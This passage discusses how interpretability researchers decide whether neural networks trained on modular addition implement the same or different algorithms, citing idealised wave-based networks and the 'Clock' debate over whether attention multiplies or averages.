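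Algorithms can also be distinguished more finely. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealised networks for modular addition, built from smooth waves, square waves or a mixture. All three reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit, but they differ in how clearly the right answer stands out from the noise. Whether they are three algorithms or three versions of one depends on whether that difference matters to the person asking.

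Researchers can choose the grain according to what they want to predict. To predict the effect of removing one frequency from a network, they need to know only that several frequencies contribute to its answer. To predict which input pairs the network will then get wrong, they need to know whether it averages or multiplies. Two researchers who choose different grains for these purposes do not contradict each other.

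Some answers to "is it the same algorithm?" are better than others, even though no single level of granularity is correct. Once both sides have specified the steps they mean, experiments can show whether a network carries them out. In the disagreement about the Clock, for example, experiments can show whether attention multiplies the waves or only averages them.
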